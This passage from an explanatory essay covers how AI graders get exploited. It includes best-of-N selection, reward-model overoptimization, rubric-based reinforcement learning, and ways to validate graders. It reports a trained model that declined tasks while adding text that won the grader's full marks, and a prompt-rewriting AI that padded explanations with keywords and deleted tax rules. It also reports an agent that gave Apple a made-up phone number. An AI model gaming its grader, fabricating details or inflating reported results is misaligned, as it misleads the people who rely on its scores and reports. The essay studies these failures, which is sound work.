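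Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same effect for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose a grader's scores for right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while its scores for wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The top scores are then:

| Answers of each kind | Best right answer | Best wrong answer |
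| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 + 1.16 = 2.16 | 1.5 × 1.16 = 1.74 |
| 100 | 1 + 2.51 = 3.51 | 1.5 × 2.51 = 3.76 |

Wrong answers score lower than right ones on average, but their scores vary more. Given one of each, the grader usually scores the right answer higher, and picking the top-scoring answer from a small pool works well. In a large pool, the wider spread matters more than the lower average, so a wrong answer usually gets the top score. The best-scoring right and wrong answers have equal scores when Mₙ = 2, which takes about 27 answers of each kind.

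El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more extreme example, a simulated recommendation system whose users become addicted to what they see. The measure used to choose the system underestimated this effect, but its correlation with users' real satisfaction was 0.8. Of 100,000 versions, the one with the highest measured value (61,099) had a real value of only 986, while the best version had a real value of 56,539. They describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems.

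### When choosing by score works

Choosing by score is safe, even with very many drafts, if the grader's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are graders trained to predict which outputs people prefer. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and on text written by a language model they were close to a bell curve. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, though neither test could rule out rare extreme cases. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that quality scores for 8,192 answers to each of four prompts departed from a bell curve, particularly in the tails, so the exact figures in our first model are idealised.

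The assumption that a grader's errors are independent of the output's true quality is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues think it probably fails in practice, because quality has declined in experiments that trained models against graders of this type, and light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't explain that decline.

Mild selection is safer under either kind of failure. With ten drafts, the rare flaw reduced the winner's expected quality only from 1.2 to 1.0, still far better than sending a random draft. A firm can also select less strictly by picking a draft at random, with higher-scoring drafts more likely to be picked. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses this method and concludes that, when the grader is imperfect, the best strength of selection lies between ignoring the scores and always taking the top one.

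Gui and colleagues tested mild selection on real data, using 13 reward models and five kinds of task. Each question had 32 answers from each of four language models. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. One reward model picked a correct program most often when choosing between two, and 5.9 percentage points less often when choosing from 32. Three others, choosing from 32, picked a correct program 8 to 17 points less often than random choice would have.

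An ordinary check of how accurately a grader ranks right answers above wrong ones would have caught most of these bad graders. That accuracy predicted almost as well as a statistic designed to examine only the grader's top scores where limiting the number of answers would help. But the experiment used only 32 answers per question, so it was unlikely to show the effect of a flaw as rare as ours.

The remaining safeguard is a grader whose errors are unrelated to anything the search can find. A tired human marker comes close if tiredness adds a random amount to each mark, because no style of letter benefits. But an AI grader with its randomness turned off makes errors that depend on the text, so a system that produces enough drafts will eventually write one that the grader badly overrates.

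## What happens when a model is trained to please its grader?

Unlike picking the best of 100 letters, training changes the AI system itself, so it can make badly overrated letters more common. In the usual method, reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and a training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If one draft in 200 exploits a flaw in the grader, training can make drafts like it the model's usual output.

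### A large grader in place of people

The best-known measurement of this effect is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the "gold" grader, in place of people. They trained smaller graders on its judgments of about 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained language models to score well with the smaller graders and checked the results with the gold one.

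The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small grader's score kept rising. Let *d* be the distance that training has moved the model's outputs from where they started (the square root of a standard statistical measure, the KL divergence). The gain in gold score closely followed the formula

R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. A larger β means that the grader's faults cost more as training continues. The gain is greatest at d = exp(α/β − 1) and has vanished at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far. Since *d* grew roughly in line with the number of training steps, the formula implies that someone who trains for 2.7 times too long loses everything that training had achieved.

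When the small graders were made larger, the gold grader's scores peaked higher and declined more slowly. Training the small graders on more data also helped. A larger trained model didn't exploit its grader any more than a smaller one did. The experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old, and the gold grader was itself only a proxy for people. If the small graders had learned a fault from the gold grader, exploiting that fault would have looked like progress.

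### How a rubric becomes a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied training on medical and scientific questions, where developers now often use rubrics as the reward. An AI grader answers yes or no for each criterion, and a formula turns the answers into a number between 0 and 1:

reward = (points for good features present + points for bad features absent) / total points

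Suppose we add a four-point penalty to the shopkeeper's rubric for telling the client to stop paying rent immediately. The beautifully written reply that gives this advice drops from 7 out of 10 to 7 out of 14, or 0.50. The dense reply that warns against it rises from 6 out of 10 to 10 out of 14, or 0.71, so the safer reply now scores higher. The formula allows such penalties, but the rubrics in the experiment had none, although a few criteria required an absence of errors.

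Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, four times, twice on medicine and twice on science. In each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers with the same rubrics but played no part in the training. On the model's answers from before these runs, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

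Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had credited since the last check, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training run | Share of new credits rejected by the panel |
| --- | --- |
| Medicine, weak grader | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
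| Science, strong grader | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel judged about two thirds of the model's new credits to be undeserved. The usual validation would have suggested a much smaller problem, because the weak grader wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria in the untrained model's answers. Errors are more common among new credits because an answer can earn one either by improving or by triggering a grading mistake.

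The wrongly given credits, 53,447 in total, were of three kinds:

- In 36.0% of them, the criterion asked for several things and the grader accepted some of them. A letter that only warns about losing the lease might get credit for "warns about losing the lease and explains why".
- In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied.
- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic, or mentioned a related idea, but didn't make the required point.

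The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

Scores showed the same rise and fall on HealthBench, a separate benchmark that uses rubrics written by physicians. Under the weak grader, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. Under the strong grader, it reached 31.6% by step 450. So far, a better grader seems to solve most of the problem.

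### Better with the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare the untrained medical model to the one trained with the strong grader. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions, but without them it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

The same three models made both sets of comparisons, so a weak grader can't explain the reversal. When they marked the answers from 1 to 7 without a rubric, the trained model was ahead only on completeness:

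| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is the rubrics, in which criteria that reward an answer for including something made up 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for correctness or the absence of a fault made up 8.6%. Listing facts that a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way an answer might mislead or ramble, which nobody can do. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in criteria for including a safety disclaimer, which takes only a sentence to add, from 25.6% met before training to 60.4% afterwards.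 The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, when marking without a rubric, the panel had instructions to penalise padding and to score a long list with several errors below a short answer with none. As answers met more of the inclusion criteria, they contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. A reader who wants thorough coverage might therefore prefer the longer answers. Second, the reference is a panel of AIs. Medical and science experts agreed with its members on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but that check didn't cover which of two whole answers was better.

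The effect was also milder on HealthBench's questions, where the same trained model's overall mark fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. This may be because its answers to these questions became only 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times in the main test. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller drop to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on correctness or the absence of faults. But the rubrics can't explain the overall marks, because the panel gave those marks without seeing any rubric and the model had trained on different ones.

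### Full marks for declining the task

Checking with a second AI grader works only if answers that fool the first don't also fool the second. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where the same answers fooled both. As in the OpenAI study, they trained small graders to copy a gold grader, here the model gpt-oss-120b, and then used those graders to train other models. Some graders scored answers immediately, while others reasoned step by step first.

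The graders that scored immediately produced the familiar rise and fall, and larger ones only delayed the fall. Giving one of these graders a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold grader, raised its agreement with the gold grader from 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect, but did not prevent the fall.

With graders that reasoned first, the gold score kept rising throughout training, but this didn't mean the problem was solved. In more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the model had declined the task and added text that led the grader to accept the refusal as correct.

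The same model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where a different grader, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. That put it above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%), although it had persuaded the grader without doing the writing. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that a small model was one of the best creative writers available.

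Validating the graders on ordinary answers did not predict which one would train a model to fool the gold grader. Two graders of the same size agreed with the gold grader almost equally well (0.86 and 0.85), but training with one produced the model that fooled it, while training with the other produced the usual decline. Rewriting the gold grader's instructions to guard against these answers didn't help.

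*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had warned that more capable models might manipulate their graders. Llama-3.1-8B is not very capable, but it could learn to do this without a plan because training reinforces whatever scores well. The gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the model had found something that worked. But two other models trained the same way did less well on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are also both from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, so the result doesn't show that the same approach would work on current graders from other companies.

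### Better marks for the same contract review

A developer can also seek higher scores without training the model. One AI does the work, another rewrites the first one's instructions, and the developer keeps each version of the instructions that scores better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes doing this for months on contract analysis, legal compliance checks and code review.

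In one legal task, an AI agent had to find faulty clauses and explain what was wrong, and an AI grader compared its explanations with a human reviewer's. Another AI, which rewrote the agent's instructions, found that certain keywords raised the grade, so it instructed the agent to start every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faults.

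In another case, a software bug had labelled an agreement as compliant even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses. When the agent correctly objected, the grader marked its answer wrong, and the rewriting AI then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The wrong label therefore made the agent worse at its job, whereas in a one-off evaluation it would only have lowered the agent's score.

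Wahi also tried to improve a grader of code quality by rewording its rubric. After four rounds, its exact agreement with the reference scores had fallen from 46.3% to 42.6%. Having the grader write its reasons before its score, with no change to the rubric, raised agreement to 51.9%. The test covered only 54 projects, so 42.6% and 51.9% represent 23 and 28 matches, and a model had supplied 39 of the reference scores.

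These are one engineer's reports from single runs, mostly on sets of fewer than 20 cases, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The method sometimes worked. On the largest set, after Wahi added fixed rules that no AI could override, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for improvement and by 10.5 points on 19 cases kept aside. The similar gains suggest a real improvement, though the gain on the 19 cases amounts to only two more passes.

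### When people confirm the gains

AI graders have a better record inside search systems. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, cites an experiment in which an AI grader reordered the documents found by each entry in a 2024 search competition. According to human assessments of relevance, this improved the results of several entries. Dietz concludes that such gains are real, and that aiming for an AI grader's approval often produces results that people also prefer.

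Unlike the model in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the search system chooses among existing documents, and moving a page up the list can't make it more persuasive to the grader. Creative writing offers a closer comparison. In *LitBench* (2025), human readers confirmed that a grader that did well on the benchmark could select better stories. When Liu and colleagues used a grader to train a writing model, the model stopped writing. The graders were different, but we would expect these results if selecting from a limited number of outputs is safer than long training.

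Selection can't be the whole explanation. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of Dietz's argument, reports that people have also confirmed gains in systems that write answers using ideas from AI graders. Training, too, often brings real gains at first. The medical model with the weak grader was still improving on HealthBench at step 200, so its results up to that point would have supported Dietz's argument.

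An experiment with deliberately faulty graders also suggests that the amount of training matters. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a grader a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and recorded when the model began to exploit it. The model did so after 68 to 478 steps in six of the eight settings, and didn't in the other two. Models found a bias sooner if the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers. Biases that took longer to find could still do harm. On HealthBench, training with an unaltered grader raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

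Another possible explanation is that people checked the search results, while AIs checked the trained models. This might explain part of Mahmoud and colleagues' result, if doctors like the longer answers, but it can't explain Liu and colleagues' result, since anyone who reads those answers can see that the model hasn't done the task.

Dietz lists four conditions for trusting an AI grader's evaluation:

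- The grader is independent of the system it scores.
- It answers separate, specific questions instead of giving one overall mark.
- It relies on material from people that an AI couldn't have guessed.
- People keep checking it on new systems.

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel had no part in the training, and the rubrics contained specific questions, but the panel still preferred the trained model when grading with those rubrics, so independence and specific questions were not enough. The training rubrics were machine-made, and nobody checked new answers by hand during training. Human-written rubrics and checking new answers by hand may be the important conditions, but no experiment here tests them separately.

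Even in search, the grader's scores stop being reliable once systems use it as a component. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method. BM25 would then get a perfect score regardless of how good its results were. An AI grader can improve a search system and also exaggerate the improvement. Dietz argues from earlier studies and doesn't measure how large the exaggeration is.

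### Stronger graders and earlier stops

The simplest fix is to train with a stronger grader. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, overall quality on the seven-point scale then fell by 0.95 instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But this is expensive, because the grader has to mark every answer at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say their stronger grader costs 20 times as much as the one they trained with.

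Their own repair is much cheaper. At each step, the training program ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always pay. All answers to the same prompt face the same criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair. The stronger grader gave these results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science questions:

| Training method | Best score during training | Average score late in training |
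| --- | --- | --- |
| All criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The seven-point improvement late in training was the largest in the study. In medicine, the largest was three points. Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Ordinary training, stopped at its best point, would have scored about ten points higher than training with dropped criteria did late in the run. But to find that point, a developer has to check the model regularly with the stronger grader.

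Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to tell when to stop training without using another grader. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, collect its answers, and calculate how likely the model would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria, and they would stop training when it stops rising. In all four runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's marks. But the panel also used the rubric, so the method can't show whether the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

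### Repairing the rubric

Other researchers revise the rubric while the model trains. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes between a criterion with a loophole, which needs rewriting, and a missing criterion, which needs adding. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses rubrics that change as a research agent finds new evidence or behaves in new ways. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains that *DR Tulu* adds rules against new tricks as they appear. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric writer alongside the model so that the criteria keep separating good answers from bad ones. *MetaRubric* (2026) changes the criteria in response to the model's errors and uses three stronger AI graders to assess the result.

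Researchers can also look for loopholes in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another repairs the rubric so that the answer no longer passes. For example, a rubric that asks only for the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. The repaired rubric would also check the continent.

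On pairs of answers where one was known to be better, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that an AI wrote in one go. The repaired rubrics were right only 71.7% of the time when the attacks used to repair them were an AI's descriptions of possible faults instead of actual answers. Models trained with the repaired rubrics also came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. But GPT-4.1 graded those comparisons, which included Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues' model had won high scores from GPT-4.1 on a version of the same benchmark.

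*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily an AI could exploit rubrics written by 11 models. Each task called for a conclusion that the supplied evidence couldn't support. One asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, though the evidence included no trials testing whether it prevents infection. The rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant the drug had no chance of working. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest one that explained why no figure was possible scored 36.

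Across 150 such tasks, the attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. An attack counted as a success if it scored at least as well as the honest answer while breaking the rules about what the evidence allowed. These rates also depend heavily on the AI that checked for violations. For one set of 45 rubrics, three versions of the checker found 15, 34 and 30 successes, even though the attacks and marks were the same.

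On the 45 hardest tasks, attacks beat at least 36% of each model's rubrics, but they beat none of the rubrics that followed a prepared statement of what an honest answer could and couldn't claim. One of the researchers had inspected all the statements by hand. As with the invoice in the shopkeeper's case, someone had to work out what the evidence showed before the rubric could reward the right answer.

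## Which ways of grading keep their meaning?

If a rubric needs an expert to study the evidence first, grading gets expensive, and anyone who wants a meaningful grade has to decide where to spend the expert's time. There are at least five alternatives to having a machine score the output:

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enter an existing contest | Whether the work meets a standard people already apply to one another | The markers' time | A developer can enter many times and report only the wins |
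| Give an agent one long, real task | What an agent can do in good conditions | Days of expert reading | A single run may be lucky or unlucky |
| Reuse work someone has just finished | Whether an agent could have done that person's task | Part of an hour per attempt | The person may prefer their own solution |
| Compare blind with professional work | Which of the two experts prefer | Over an hour per comparison | The tasks leave out the rest of the job |
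| Measure results downstream | What changes once people use AI | Months of data | Other causes affect the results |

### Borrowing the Olympiad's markers

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest, school students write proofs for six very hard problems. In 2025, its official markers also graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google's model solved five of the six problems perfectly and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal.

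Google had to invent very little to get this grade. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, explains that two people mark each solution with detailed rubrics. They revise the rubrics when a solution raises a new issue, and they argue over the marks. This process answers much of Sadler's objection that important criteria emerge during marking. Google also submitted its solutions anonymously.

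OpenAI announced a gold-level result at the same time, but the Olympiad's markers had not graded it, according to Maginative. The Olympiad officially graded Google's written answers and confirmed that they were complete and correct, but it did not validate the model or the process that produced them. Google had given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints.

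Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests doing the same elsewhere, such as having an AI system try to publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. This works less well where the existing judges often disagree and entering is easy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and mention only the ones that get in. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 of them gives an 88% chance that at least one gets in. Requiring developers to declare all their entries in advance would help, but conference reviewers are already short of time.

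### Watching an agent do one real job

CRUX, a collaboration of researchers from universities and other organisations, gives agents long real-world tasks and studies what they do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, describe the first trial, in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, although a person had to step in once when it forgot where it had stored some login details.

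The trial cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on developing the app, and nearly all the rest was spent on having the agent keep checking whether Apple had finished its review. The researchers also read the agent's records and found that it had given Apple a made-up phone number. A program that only checked whether the app was in the store would have passed the agent and missed the made-up number.

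CRUX trials let people help the agent because an agent can fail a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as a website that requires visitors to prove they are human. A trial is meant to show what an agent can do when someone removes such obstacles, which gives early warning of abilities that may soon be common. One trial can't show how often the agent would succeed, since an agent that completes a task one time in five has a 20% chance of looking fully capable. For the same reason, Kapoor and colleagues say that such trials can't cleanly rank models.

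In their trial, Kirgis and colleagues used graders who knew the subject unusually well. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. They gave the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the main question of each paper, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit per question. The teams, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

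The agent did all the programming without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. It had tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. It also left more than half of its budget for AI use unspent. AI reviewers had noticed many of the same faults along the way and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats, so in this case the AI reviews were more useful than the agent's response to them.

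The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. This is a case study of only two papers, though a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same problems. Both models are now behind the best available, so the low marks may become outdated before the method does.

### Checking work you have just done

Checking work is easiest for someone who has just done the same task. Before starting a software task, an engineer can save a copy of the code and write a rough note of the goal. After the engineer finishes, an AI turns the note into full instructions and drafts a list of conditions for a good solution, which the engineer checks. An agent then attempts the task from the saved copy, and the engineer decides whether its work could have replaced their own.

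The aim is to spend about as much time grading a task over its lifetime as doing it once. If each grading takes 5% of the time needed to do the task, a ten-hour task can be graded 20 times, for half an hour each. The 5% is a guess. Clear failures should take less time and near misses more.

This method could include tasks that benchmarks usually leave out because nobody can write a test for them. Leaving them out probably makes agents look better at long projects than they are, since agents do best when they can measure their own progress.

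One weakness is that the instructions may include decisions the engineer reached only by doing the work, so the agent doesn't have to make them. If an AI grader replaces the engineer, it may also reject a good solution that differs from the original, as many tests in SWE-Bench Pro did. And the method doesn't suit strategy documents or exploratory research, which even their authors can't judge quickly.

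### A year of marking for one model

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses blind comparison to grade a wide range of office work. Professionals turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI work with a professional's without being told which was which.

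The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. This figure makes the model look closer to the professionals than it was, because ties count in the model's favour. If the two were equally good and a tenth of comparisons ended in a tie, the model would win or tie 55% of the time.

Experts who grade work without being told which model produced it also reward appearance. Claude's strength was formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because Grok's responses occasionally included its name.

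Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers collected three outputs per task from each model, and three people graded each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that is nearly a year of full-time work, though graders could save some time by ranking several outputs together.

OpenAI therefore also built an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. A grader that flipped a coin would score 50% on this measure. The automatic grader beat that by about 16 points, roughly three quarters of the experts' margin of about 21 points.

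GDPval's automatic grader agreed with experts less often on work by strong OpenAI models. The grader was based on GPT-5, so it may have favoured answers like its own. But strong models' work is also harder to tell from a professional's, and experts agreed with each other less about it too. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts, and they excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because it couldn't grade them reliably. Even so, Kapoor and colleagues note that published GDPval results now commonly come from GDPval-AA, a version with an AI grader. GDPval-AA has the same tasks, but it no longer measures what experts prefer.

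The expert version has critics as well. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval by February 2026, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. It compares benchmark builders to people who search under a streetlight because that is where they can see.

The article's author instead tried AI on three tasks from the job. Claude Code's version of an interactive economic model worked but gave wrong predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors that, even after giving it about 40 comments, the author would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article to a publishing site but invented the footnotes. Only one person ran these tests, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each task, and the tools are now old, but the tests include the fiddly work that GDPval leaves out.

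Burnham defends GDPval on the grounds that it never tested whole jobs. A model gets the documents it needs and has to produce a finished piece of work, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is. The GDPval paper describes the same limit and lists communication between people among the things the benchmark doesn't cover. A small economic effect is also weak evidence against the benchmark, because technologies such as electricity took decades to spread. The evidence would be stronger if firms had used AI widely for tasks like GDPval's and gained nothing.

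### From code written to software released

Measuring results after people start using AI avoids having to guess which tasks matter. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity, measured by the number of saved changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But software releases rose by only 30%.

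Quartz (2026) reports gains that shrank at each step from writing code to releasing software. Developers using interactive assistants wrote 741% more lines of code, submitted 65% more code for review and released 20% more software. Using lines of code to estimate the gain in releases would have overstated it by a factor of about 37.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that people still have to do, such as reviewing code. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. A standard formula shows how strong this limit is. Let A be the AI's contribution and H the human one, both starting at 1, and suppose they matter equally:

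output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, while H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited A would raise it by only 26%.

The 30% is therefore a poor measure of how well AI writes code, because the same tool would produce a larger gain at a company that also sped up its reviews. Downstream measures are better for deciding whether to buy a tool than for finding its flaws.

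Release counts are proxies too. If a company rewards releases, its developers may split one release into two. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. The new apps may have been poor, or people may only have had no more time to spend on apps.

### Testing the grader first

Most of these methods become much cheaper if an AI does some of the grading. Before relying on an AI grader, a developer should at least check whether it can tell better work from worse when the quality is already known, whether improvements in score also appear with a different grader, and whether experts approve of the outputs it scores highest.

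For the first test, a builder needs pairs that differ in quality but not in an obvious feature like length, which was the problem with the drafts in JudgmentBench. The builder could, for example, take a good letter to the shopkeeper and replace the warning about losing the lease with a harmless sentence of the same length. The grader should give the altered letter a lower mark. It shouldn't give the good letter a higher mark when 300 words of repetition are added.

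Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, ran a version of this test on scientific writing. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from each of a set of good research papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. AI graders that chose between the two preferred the model's section 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. When they used ordinary AI-written rubrics, they gave the model's section the higher score every time. These rubrics listed facts from the paper, so they favoured sections that tried to summarise the whole paper and penalised authors who had left things out on purpose.

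The researchers then had an AI repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics to raise the human sections' scores relative to the model's. On papers not used in this process, the average human score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

A grader can pass such a test by learning to recognise human writing, whether or not it is good. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.6's sections with those from human papers of different quality. The human lead was 1.39 points for high-quality papers, 0.95 for medium and 0.37 for low. A grader that only detected human authorship would have given the poor papers as large a lead as the good ones. The poor papers may have kept a 0.37-point lead because they were still slightly better than GPT-5.6's writing, or because the rubrics give a small bonus for sounding human.

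The method also assumes that experts write better than the model. Where that is false, the method would produce a grader that marks down better work.

Li and colleagues also provide a good example of the second test. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-27B, with the new rubrics in two rounds, writing a fresh set of rubrics before each round to target the model's remaining faults. They wrote a third set afterwards and never trained on it. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the training, graded the results on a scale where human writing scores 10:

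| Model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After one round, the model scored above human writers on the first set of rubrics, which it had trained with. It scored much worse than before on the second set and no better on the third. After two rounds, it had gained 3.2 points on the first set but only 1.2 on the third. The true improvement may be somewhat larger than 1.2 points, because the researchers designed the third set to expose the model's remaining faults.

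The choice of rubrics also affects the ranking. Li and colleagues rank models by their lowest score on the three sets, which puts the small model ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, by 9.6 to 9.4. On the third set both score 9.6, so the lead comes from rubrics that only the small model had trained on.

For the third test, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1 in a similar comparison. This is good evidence that the model really improved, although the researchers had designed the method themselves. It doesn't show that the model writes as well as people, because the comparison included no human text.

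Reading a small sample of the top-scoring outputs needn't take long, but it can miss problems. If an expert reads 30 and finds nothing wrong, up to about 10% of the top-scoring outputs could still be bad. The 30 should come from the system as customers will use it. If a firm plans to send the best of every 100 letters, its experts should read letters chosen the same way.

Simple counts can also reveal faults that an AI grader misses. After training, the story model's sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 in the human stories. When Li and colleagues added a small program that rewarded more human-like sentence lengths and punctuation, the average fell to about 20, but the rubric score was 8.2 with or without the program.

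### The case for a flawed benchmark

Human grading can be inconsistent and affected by untidy handwriting. An automatic grader can be wrong too, but unlike a tired human's marking, it can be rerun by anyone looking for the reason. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because the tasks and tests were available to inspect.

Repeatability also lets researchers run a new model on an old benchmark the day the model comes out and compare it with every earlier model on the same questions. Kapoor and colleagues, among the strongest advocates of open-ended trials, accept that such trials lack this advantage. They cite the statistician David Donoho's view that shared benchmarks have been the "secret sauce" of progress in AI.

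### Are classic benchmarks finished?

*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* argues that the old way of building these tests no longer works. Builders used to write text-only questions that were easy to grade and that experts could answer within hours but AI couldn't. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, lasted about two years before the best models came close to the highest score they were likely to reach. According to Epoch AI, builders now have to give up at least one of those features, for instance by adding pictures, setting much longer tasks, or accepting answers that are hard to grade. They can also keep grading easy by setting problems that no person has solved but whose solutions a program can check.

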